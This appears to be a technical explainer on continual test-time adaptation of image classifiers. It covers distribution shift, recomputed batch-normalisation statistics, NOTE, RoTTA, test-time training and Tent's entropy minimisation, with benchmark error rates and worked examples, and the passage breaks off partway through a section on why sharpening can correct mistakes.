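# Continual test-time adaptation: accuracy gains, memory and compute costs, and error accumulation

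## What is continual test-time adaptation, and what does it assume?

Continual test-time adaptation is a family of techniques for updating a trained machine-learning model while it is in use. The techniques use only the unlabelled inputs that the model receives for prediction, and they keep updating it as those inputs change. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might be installed in a car or a wildlife camera, then receive images taken in fog, at night, or with an ageing sensor that adds noise. The images still show the same kinds of objects, but their pixel values no longer resemble those in the training set, so accuracy drops.

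The drop can be large. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier commonly used for testing, has an accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy falls to 18% on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. The 18% is an average over 15 kinds of damage at full strength, and accuracy varies widely among them. According to the error rates in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 classified 58.9% of images correctly after a strong change in brightness, but only 24.4% in fog and 2.2% under Gaussian noise.

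The source model is the trained model at deployment, before any adaptation. A distribution shift is a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

### Weights, probabilities and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable values, the weights, and hands the result to the next layer. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights. The last layer produces one score z for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

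p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class. A prediction with a high probability can still be wrong. For example, under distribution shift a network can assign a probability of 0.9 to the wrong class.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. In ordinary supervised training, the loss compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Moving all the weights a small distance against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the input forward through the layers, keeping the intermediate results in memory, and then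 working back from the loss to the first layer. Prediction needs only the forward pass, so a model that uses gradients to update its weights after deployment needs more computation and memory than one that only predicts.

### Which shifts the methods assume

Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) can change in several ways, and no method can handle all of them. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives simple examples.

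In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y | x) stays the same, so the correct label for a given input does not change. An example is a classifier of cats and dogs trained on photographs and then given cartoons. In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but the appearance of each class does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels, p(y | x), changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a label that is correct in one region is wrong in another.

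The same chapter explains why some assumption is unavoidable. If every "cat" label became "dog" while the images stayed the same, no method could detect the change from unlabelled images alone. Covariate shift is easier to handle because the change is visible in the inputs and the old labels still apply.

Xiao and Snoek (2024) surveyed more than 400 papers in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* and found that the large majority of methods address covariate shift. Most work on the continual setting also assumes a closed set of classes, where every input belongs to a class the source model already has. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) name only one work, from 2026, that includes unfamiliar classes in the continual setting. Almost none of the evidence therefore covers cases such as a wildlife camera photographing a species absent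 from the model's training set.

### The online loop

Inputs arrive as a stream, and the model processes them in groups called batches, often of 64 images or so. At each step the system receives a batch, predicts its labels, updates the model and discards the batch. The general form of the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the current batch, η for the learning rate and L for an unsupervised loss, one that depends on the inputs and the model's outputs but on no label. At the start, θ₀ is the source model. The update may cover all the weights or a small fraction of them, and some methods replace the gradient with a correction that needs no backpropagation.

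Most commonly, the model predicts on each batch before updating on it, so a batch influences only the predictions for later batches. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, score a method only on these first predictions. Sreeram and colleagues point out that the usual evaluation delivers the next batch only after the model has finished adapting to the last one. This is generous, because a real camera keeps producing images while the model adapts.

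Writing the rule out over many steps shows what is peculiar about it:

θₜ = θ₀ − η [∇L(x₀; θ₀) + ∇L(x₁; θ₁) + … + ∇L(xₜ₋₁; θₜ₋₁)]

The current weights include every past update, and each gradient was computed with weights that earlier updates had changed. No term in the basic rule pulls the model back towards θ₀. So updates based on wrong predictions can make later predictions worse (error accumulation), and the model can lose abilities it had at deployment, such as accuracy on ordinary clear images (forgetting).

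Whether a step helps at all depends on how the unsupervised loss relates to the true one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state the requirement formally. Write ψ for the expected unsupervised loss and ℓ for the expected loss with correct labels. They assume that, for some constants α > 0 and ζ ≥ 0,

⟨∇ψ(θ), ∇ℓ(θ)⟩ ≥ α ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² − ζ

The left side measures how closely the two gradients align. A small step against ∇ψ changes the true loss by about −η⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩, so the condition guarantees an improvement whenever ‖∇ℓ‖² is larger than ζ/α. The guarantee therefore tolerates some mismatch between the losses when the model is badly wrong and the true gradient is steep. It no longer holds close to the best reachable weights, where a step that lowers the unsupervised loss may raise the true one. Zhou and colleagues assume this condition only within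 a limited distance of the source weights, and nobody can check it during deployment, because ℓ requires labels.

### How the setting differs from its neighbours

Several older approaches also fit a model to new data. They differ mainly in what data they need and when they use it.

| Setting | Original training data | New data | When the weights change | What happens to the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
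| Retraining (fine-tuning) | Not required | Labelled | Before redeployment | Model then frozen |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled, available in advance | Before deployment | Model then frozen |
| Continual learning | Sometimes stored and replayed | Labelled, task after task | During training, often over several passes | Carried forward |
| Test-time adaptation with restarts | None | Unlabelled | During use | Dropped at each restart |
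| Continual test-time adaptation | None | Unlabelled, changing | During use, one pass | Carried forward |

Retraining on labelled examples is the safest remedy where possible, but someone has to collect and label the examples, and the model must keep making predictions in the meantime. Domain adaptation needs no new labels but requires the training data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, list reasons why that data may be unavailable or impractical to use: a supplier may distribute a model without it to save bandwidth, protect privacy or make a profit, and reprocessing it during use may take too much computation. The rule against using source data is not always followed strictly. Niu, Wu and colleagues, for instance, gather a small set of unlabelled ordinary images before adaptation starts, and find that about 500 are enough on ImageNet-C.

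Continual learning sounds closest to continual test-time adaptation, and both share the problem of forgetting. In continual learning, a model may lose skill at a task it learned earlier in the sequence. Maharana and colleagues stress that a model undergoing continual test-time adaptation can instead lose the general competence that the developer checked before deployment.

The same adaptation method can return to the source weights after every batch, return to them whenever the condition changes, or never return to them. The second option requires a signal that the condition has changed. Wang, Fink and colleagues measured how much this signal helps Tent, a method that trains a model towards more confident predictions, on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. With a WideResNet-28 classifier and 15 corruptions in turn, the average error was 18.6% when Tent restarted at every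 change and 20.7% when it never restarted. The unadapted model had an error of 43.5%.

Continual test-time adaptation developed in stages. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) continued training a network during use on a side task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. The standard version discarded the update after each image, while an online version kept it. Both required a special training procedure beforehand. Tent removed that requirement, so any suitable trained classifier could adapt. In 2022, Wang, Fink and colleagues focused on environments that keep changing, named the continual setting, and proposed a method for it called CoTTA.

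More recently, "test-time" has also been used for techniques in which a model uses extra computation on a hard question. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish these from test-time adaptation, which alters the model's state, while additional search or sampling typically leaves the model unchanged.

### The corruption benchmarks and the standard protocol

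Most of the evidence comes from datasets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation photographs and applied 15 kinds of corruption by algorithm:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

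Many of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so each of the 50,000 validation images has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to 10,000 small test images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C applies it to 10,000 in a hundred classes.

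Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C as a test for finished networks and asked researchers not to train on its images. Adaptation methods do train on them, though without labels and usually after making the prediction that is scored for each image. ImageNet-C results for adapted and frozen models therefore measure somewhat different things.

Early studies adapted the source model to one corruption at a time and restored it before the next. The standard continual protocol, introduced by Wang, Fink and colleagues, runs the corruptions one after another at severity 5, without resetting the weights. The corruption changes abruptly, and the model isn't told when. On CIFAR-10-C this gives a stream of 150,000 images. For ImageNet-C the length varies between studies. Maharana and colleagues use 75,000 images, 5,000 per corruption, while Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, joined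 the full sets into a stream of 750,000. This tenfold difference matters because errors may build up slowly, so naming the dataset without the stream length doesn't fully describe an experiment.

### Harder streams

In the standard protocol, every condition lasts equally long and its images arrive in random order. Zhou and colleagues describe departures from this protocol in how the underlying distribution changes and in how strongly neighbouring inputs depend on one another.

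Change may be gradual, as when dust collects on a lens or day turns to night. Wang, Fink and colleagues simulated this by raising each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lowering it again, switching to the next type only at the mildest level. Press and colleagues blended pairs of corruptions in a benchmark called CCC, with runs of 7.5 million images. A gradual stream is not necessarily easier, because it has no clear point at which to restart adaptation.

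Conditions may also recur. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested on driving photographs taken in real fog, night, rain and snow, with 400 of each, and repeated the cycle ten times. A good method should do at least as well on the night photographs in the tenth cycle as in the first. In irregular streams, conditions return in no fixed order and last for unequal periods. Some periods are so short that the model has barely begun to adjust before the next one starts. Short periods also produce batches that mix several conditions, so no single correction suits the whole batch.

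Correlation in time is a separate difficulty. Consecutive frames from a car on a motorway, for example, contain mostly cars. *NOTE* (2022) pointed out that earlier methods assumed independent samples from a fixed distribution, and replaced that assumption with one in which the distribution depends on time. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) combined correlated sampling with changing conditions. Its experiments draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, and a setting controls how strongly one class dominates each batch. This simulates correlation, and the paper leaves tests in real-world scenarios to future work.

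Zhou and colleagues put a number on the loss of information. If dependence between inputs fades geometrically with their distance in the stream, at a rate ϱ between 0 and 1, then a batch of B correlated images is worth, by their bound, only

B / (1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ))

independent ones for estimating a gradient. With ϱ = 0.25 the divisor is 5, and a batch of 64 images counts as about 13. Larger batches make up for some of this, but they do not repair the other consequence of correlation. When one class fills the screen for a minute and another for the next, the class proportions p(y) are moving too, so the stream contains label shift as well as covariate shift, and the assumption behind most of the methods no longer holds.

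## What does recomputing normalisation statistics achieve, and when does it fail?

The simplest way to adapt a classifier during use is to replace the averages stored in its batch normalisation layers with averages from the current batch. This leaves the weights unchanged and needs no labels or gradients. ResNet-50 and many similar classifiers have these layers throughout.

### What goes wrong with the stored statistics

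Each layer of an image classifier produces a set of grids called channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Batch normalisation rescales every channel c separately:

y = γ_c (x − μ_c) / √(σ_c² + ε) + β_c

Here x is a value in the channel, μ_c and σ_c² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ_c and shift β_c are the affine parameters, which the network learns in training. During training, the layer calculates μ_c and σ_c² over all images in the batch and positions in the grid. It also keeps a running average of both, and the finished network uses these stored values for every input, so a prediction doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

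The stored values suit new data only if the channel's activations are distributed as they were in training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, with γ = 1 and β = 0, but has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in fog.

| Value in clear weather | Same feature in fog | Output with stored statistics | Output with recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
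| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

Many networks next apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In clear weather, it sets roughly half of this channel's values to zero. In fog, with the stored statistics, it changes almost none of them, because zero now lies four standard deviations below the mean. The next layer therefore receives a pattern of inputs that did not occur in training. Recomputing the statistics restores the old pattern exactly, but only because the fog in this example just shifts and compresses the values. If fog hides the feature completely, recomputing the mean and variance cannot recover it.

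### The two studies of 2020

The idea came from domain adaptation, where a 2016 method called AdaBN recalculated the statistics over an entire new dataset. In 2020 several papers applied it to corrupted images, including *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Two studies from June of that year became the usual references.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, split the 50,000 ImageNet-C images for each corruption and severity into batches and recomputed the normalisation statistics for each batch. Averaged over all five severities, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 39.2% with its stored statistics, 48.6% with statistics from batches of 8 images, and 50.7% with statistics from all 50,000.

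Their main measure was the mean corruption error, which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the results. It fell from 76.7% to 62.2% with all the images, and to 71.4% with only one. The 25 other architectures they tried typically improved by about 10 points. These gains suggest that corrupted images keep much of their useful information, and that the network loses it through bad scaling.

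Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached a mean corruption error of 60.28% with a ResNet-50. To test whether the gain depends on using statistics from the batch being classified, they froze the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches of that corruption. Performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that the statistics need to come from the right condition but not from the same batch.

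Both studies found cases where recomputing the statistics did not help. Nado and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs whose channel statistics hardly differ from those of the training set. Recomputing lowered accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32% because it replaced good estimates from the whole training set with rougher ones from a batch. Very large training sets also reduce the benefit. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, Schneider and colleagues cut the mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. For the same architecture first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error fell only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. The larger training set had probably already exposed these models to similar image defects.

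### Blending old and new statistics

When a batch is small, its statistics are relevant but unreliable, while the stored ones are reliable but out of date. Schneider and colleagues combine the two:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

σ² = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

The subscript s marks the stored source statistics, t marks those of the test batch, and n is the number of images in the batch. N is a pseudo-sample size, which weights the stored statistics as if they came from N additional images. The layer uses only the batch statistics when N = 0, and the statistics it uses approach the stored ones as N goes to infinity.

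With N = 16 and a batch of 8, the stored statistics have a weight of 16/24 = 2/3 and the batch statistics 1/3. In the foggy channel, the blended mean is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 and the blended variance is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A typical foggy value of 2 then normalises to about 1.5, compared with 2 under the stored statistics and 0 under the batch's own. With a batch of 64 and the same N, the weights are 1/5 and 4/5, and the value normalises to about 0.6.

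Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. The best value depends on the size of the shift, which the operator doesn't know in advance. For their results with 8 images, they chose N using four corruptions that were not in the main test.

### Small, one-sided and mixed batches

The average of n independent values with standard deviation σ is typically off by σ/√n, so a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean. The foggy channel has a standard deviation of 0.5. If each image supplied one independent value, the mean of a batch of 4 would typically be off by about 0.25. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so every output in the batch would be shifted in the same direction by about half a standard deviation. With 64 images, the shift would be about an eighth of a standard deviation. In practice, each image supplies a value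 for every position in the grid, but neighbouring values are similar, so they add less information than independent values would.

Without the stored statistics, Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 needed about 8 images per batch to beat the unadapted model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, varied the batch size for Tent, which recomputes the statistics and also trains γ and β. With a 40-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100-C, the error was 38.6% with batches of 128, 41.5% with 16 and 57.4% with 4. These figures are for the lowest learning rate they tried, where training changes the model least, so most of the difference probably comes from the statistics.

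Even a large batch can give misleading statistics if most of its images show the same class. For example, a channel that helps to identify cars might have values around 3 for cars and around 0 for the nine other classes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. In a batch with equal numbers of every class, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 1. A typical car then produces an output of about 2.6 and everything else about −0.3, so the next layer can easily tell them apart. The mean is 3 in a batch of only cars and 0 in a batch of only birds, so subtracting it gives the typical car and the typical bird the same output, 0, and removes the signal that identified the cars.

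Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the test images, and they instruct users to do the same. A live camera can't shuffle its images without waiting for later ones. *NOTE* reports that, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, recomputed statistics gave an error of 21.6% on shuffled images and 73.4% on class-correlated ones, compared with 42.3% on both for the unadapted model. Recordings from real use showed the same effect, though less strongly. On driving images from the KITTI dataset with artificial rain, recomputing the statistics raised a ResNet-50's error from 12.3% to 35.4%. Larger batches contain more classes and recover part of the lost accuracy, but they also delay predictions.

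Batches that mix several conditions cause a different problem. If half the images are foggy and half are clear, the example channel has a combined mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. After normalisation, the foggy values centre on 0.8 and the clear ones on −0.8, so neither group has the mean of 0 that the next layer was trained on.

The two founding studies disagree on how serious this is. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still found a benefit with up to 19 corruptions mixed together. But their main comparison concerns calibration, which is how well the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. A model can become better calibrated without classifying many more images correctly, so the two results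 may be compatible.

### Repairs for correlated streams: NOTE and RoTTA

A possible remedy is to average the statistics over many batches. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average works nearly as well as using the full dataset, even when images arrive one at a time. But this assumes the images are shuffled. On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream in *NOTE*, a method that updated the statistics with a running average still had an error of 63.6%. Averaging helps little if one class dominates the stream for so long that most of the images in the average belong to it.

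NOTE deals with the problem in two steps. The first, instance-aware batch normalisation, handles each image separately from the rest of its batch. For each channel, it calculates the image's mean over the L positions in the grid and compares it with the stored mean. If the image came from the training distribution and its positions were independent, the difference would typically be about σ/√L. NOTE ignores differences smaller than four times that amount. For larger ones, it moves the stored mean towards the image's mean but stops short by the same margin. It treats the variance in the same way.

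For example, with 64 positions, a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 1, the margin is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. For an image with a channel mean of 0.3, the layer uses the stored mean. For a foggy image with a channel mean of 2, it uses 1.5. This removes most of any large deviation, which is likely to come from the weather, and keeps small ones, which may help identify the object.

The second step is to keep a memory of 64 images, sorted by predicted class. When the memory is full and an image from an under-represented class arrives, it replaces a random image from the largest class. An image from the largest class can replace only another image of that class, with a probability that falls as more of them arrive. After every 64 inputs, NOTE uses the memory to make a small update to the stored statistics and to train γ and β. Each step helped by itself on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream,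 where the error was 24.6% with the new layers alone, 27.5% with the memory alone and 21.1% with both.

The researchers trained the network with the new layers already in place, so these results do not show what happens when someone adds the layers to a finished classifier. Results on real recordings were less uniform. The error fell from 62.6% to 51.0% on HARTH, a dataset of human movements measured with accelerometers, and from 12.3% to 10.9% on the rainy KITTI images, where the drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

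RoTTA, the method proposed in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, keeps one shared set of statistics and changes it slowly:

μ_g ← 0.95 μ_g + 0.05 μ_m

μ_g starts as the stored training mean, and μ_m is the mean over a memory of 64 images. The variance follows the same rule. RoTTA divides the memory equally among the predicted classes and, within a class, prefers recent images with confident predictions. It also trains γ and β, using a slowly changing copy of the model to supply the target labels.

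The table gives error rates on class-correlated streams at severity 5. Apart from this correlation, the RoTTA experiments followed the standard continual protocol, with 10,000 images per corruption.

| Study | Benchmark and network | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | NOTE | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NOTE* | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 42.3% | 73.4% | 21.1% | not tested |
| *NOTE* | CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 66.6% | 65.0% | 47.0% | not tested |
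| *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | 43.5% | 75.2% | 31.1% | 25.2% |
| *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* | CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 46.4% | 52.9% | 73.8% | 35.0% |

NOTE's failure in the last row developed gradually, with its error rising from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. The RoTTA team used ready-made classifiers from a public collection, which may have put NOTE at a disadvantage, since NOTE's own tests used networks trained with its special layers. RoTTA's advantage did not depend on the order of the corruptions. Over ten different orders, its average error was 26.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 35.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

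This result depended on the slowly updated statistics. Replacing them with statistics computed from each batch raised RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.2% to 75.4%, about the same as with recomputation alone.

Statistics that are updated slowly also take time to adjust to a new condition. Even if the memory held only foggy images, the example channel's mean would need 14 updates, or about 900 images, to move halfway from 0 to 2. This delay is small when a condition lasts for 10,000 images but serious when it lasts for a few hundred. *BP-TTA* (2026) similarly objects that batches drawn only from a memory lag behind when conditions change often. Its method instead starts from the incoming batch, removes surplus images of common classes, and adds images of rare classes from memory.

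In later comparisons, RoTTA still has much lower error than plain recomputation on ordinary shuffled streams. Maharana and colleagues list errors of 14.7% for RoTTA and 20.4% for recomputed statistics on CIFAR-10-C, and 28.9% and 35.8% respectively on CIFAR-100-C. They took these figures from earlier publications without rerunning the methods, so the comparison does not independently replicate the results. It also does not show how well RoTTA's results on correlated streams hold up.

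### Why fresh statistics cannot amplify their own errors

If a network recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch alone, nothing carries over to the next. A batch containing only cars may produce 64 wrong predictions, but the network processes the next batch with the same source weights. The statistics also don't depend on the model's predictions, so a wrong label cannot affect later ones. Accuracy can stay poor for as long as the batches are unsuitable, but errors do not accumulate.

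On the correlated CIFAR-100-C stream in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, error stayed between 45% and 59% on all 15 corruptions when only the normalisation statistics were recomputed. With Tent, which also trains on its own predictions, error climbed from 53.3% to 98.3%.

A running average carries information forward, but the influence of old batches fades. At RoTTA's rate, a batch's influence falls below 1% of its initial value after 100 updates. Errors can still reinforce themselves in RoTTA and NOTE, because predicted labels determine which images enter the memory, and both methods train γ and β on the model's own outputs. If the model starts to confuse classes, the memory is no longer balanced. Good statistics do not protect a model from harmful training. In the RoTTA paper, replacing the cautious training procedure with plain entropy minimisation, while keeping the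 slow statistics and the memory, raised the error to 78.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 95.0% on CIFAR-100-C.

### Why layer normalisation leaves nothing to recompute

Most transformers, the architecture behind many newer image classifiers, use layer normalisation. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of features, and layer normalisation calculates a mean and a variance across that list, both in training and in use. It stores no statistics that could go out of date or need replacing with batch statistics. Because it works on one input at a time, batch size and class correlation don't affect the normalisation.

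Layer normalisation gives partial protection against distribution shift. For example, a patch with the features 1, −1, 1 and −1 already has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If fog adds 2 to every feature, layer normalisation subtracts the new mean and returns the original list. If fog adds 2 only to the first, the list becomes 3, −1, 1 and −1, and the output is about 1.5, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.9, so the change in one feature has distorted the others. Recomputed batch statistics would have corrected that feature separately if the fog affected the whole batch in the same way.

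Schneider and colleagues compared the two approaches using group normalisation, a relative of layer normalisation that calculates its statistics within each image over groups of channels. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4% on ImageNet-C. With batch normalisation, the error was 76.7% before recomputation and 62.2% after it. When they mixed the corruptions, group normalisation had the lower error, at 57.3% compared with 60.9% for recomputed batch statistics.

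Maharana and colleagues tested SegFormer-B5, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel, on driving scenes in bad weather. It scored 55.3 with recomputed statistics and 56.7 without adaptation, where higher is better. They attribute the loss to the network's layer normalisation, but recomputation would not change the results of a network with no batch normalisation at all. The loss must have another cause, perhaps batch normalisation layers elsewhere in the network.

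Layer normalisation still has a learned scale and shift for each feature, and a deployed model can train these, but only with a loss based on its own predictions. When Kim and colleagues used Tent to do this in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the model's error on ImageNet-C fell from 62.1% to 53.9%.

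## How can a model train on its own predictions?

A batch of images can supply a new mean and variance for a normalisation layer, but not the layer's scale γ and shift β or any other learned weight. Improving those weights requires a loss, and the usual loss needs labels. One substitute loss comes from a side task whose answers are already known. The others use the model's own predictions, which can be wrong.

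### A side task with known answers

Test-time training (Sun et al., 2019) rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. The applied rotation serves as the label, so this training needs no human labels.

The network has the shape of a Y. Its early layers, with weights θ_e, serve both tasks. It then splits into a main branch θ_m, which classifies the object, and a side branch θ_s, which classifies the rotation. Before deployment, the developer trains all three parts on the sum of two losses:

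L_main(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + L_rot(x; θ_e, θ_s)

During use there is no label y, so the system changes θ_e to reduce L_rot alone. It then classifies the image with the new θ_e and the old θ_m. The standard version starts afresh for each image and takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of it. The online version keeps its changes from one image to the next and takes one step per image. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the online version's accuracy with an 18-layer ResNet was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images.

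For smooth, convex losses, Sun and colleagues proved that a small gradient step on the side task, predicting rotations, also lowers the loss on the main task, recognising objects, if the inner product of the two losses' gradients is sufficiently positive. This condition resembles the alignment condition of Zhou and colleagues, and checking it also requires labels. The losses of neural networks are not convex, but the inner product still correlated strongly with the improvement in error across 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version of the method and 0.89 for the online one.

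The side task also has to be informative. With rotation prediction as the side task, test-time training raised accuracy on video frames from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, compared with the same network left fixed. Accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane images had black bars on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and a plane against the sky can look plausible at any angle. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced rotation prediction with filling in hidden parts of the image.

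### Tent as an algorithm

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no side task. Its loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, averaged over the batch:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. The procedure is:

1. Before the stream starts, discard the stored normalisation statistics and freeze every weight except γ and β in the normalisation layers.
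2. Run the batch through the network. Each batch normalisation layer calculates a mean and variance from this batch.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Backpropagate the average entropy and take one step against its gradient: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β.
5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The gradient step comes after the prediction, so only the recomputed statistics affect the current batch. A second forward pass would let the batch benefit from its own update, but would require more compute.

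Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it was related to error in their tests. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and the true loss. The changes that adaptation caused in entropy and true loss were less closely related, with a rank correlation of only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### What the entropy gradient does

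The gradient can be worked out exactly for each score z_k. From the softmax formula, raising z_k changes the probability of class j by

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j (1[j = k] − p_k)

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) ∂p_j/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

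For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy H is about 0.898. The table compares the entropy gradient with the gradients for pseudo-labelling and supervised training. Pseudo-labelling treats the top class ŷ as the true label and uses the loss −log p_ŷ. Supervised training uses the same formula with the real label in place of ŷ.

| Class | Probability | Entropy gradient | Pseudo-label gradient | Supervised gradient if class 2 is correct |
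|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.232 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.092 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.140 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of class 1 and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 taken directly on the scores would change the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. This improves the prediction if class 1 is correct and makes it worse if class 2 is correct.

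A class's score rises when its log probability, log p_k, is greater than −H, the average of all the log probabilities weighted by the probabilities themselves. The highest log probability can't be below this average, so the top class's score rises unless all the non-zero probabilities are equal. The formula doesn't use the true label, so this holds whether or not the top class is correct.

Pseudo-labelling changes the class scores in the same general direction as entropy minimisation, but lowers the runner-up's score more strongly. When the predicted label is correct, its gradient equals the supervised gradient. Systems often apply it only to predictions above a confidence threshold, to exclude some of the mistakes. Entropy minimisation gradually reduces the influence of uncertain predictions without a threshold. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the gradient of the entropy with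 respect to d is −p(1 − p)d, where p is the probability of the first class. This is zero at p = 0.5, strongest when the top class has a probability of about 0.82, and close to zero again near certainty.

Wang and colleagues compared the two losses using a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5. The error was 42.6% with recomputed statistics alone, 41.2% with thresholded pseudo-labels and 37.3% with Tent. Every method adapted to the test images before the final predictions, so these figures do not come from a single pass over a stream.

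Suppressing the runner-up class is a problem because that class is often the correct one. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. When heavy artificial frost was added to the images, the correct class was only narrowly behind the top-scoring class in a substantial fraction of the errors. Their loss therefore treats all classes close to the top as one group and raises that group relative to the strongest classes outside it. Images with several correct labels pose a similar problem. In a photograph of a dog on a bicycle, entropy falls when one correct label gains probability and the other loses it, so *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) modifies the loss.

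### Why sharpening can correct mistakes

Entropy minimisation changes which classes a model predicts because all images share the same weights. If each image had its own adjustable scores, entropy minimisation would only make the model more confident in the classes it already predicted.

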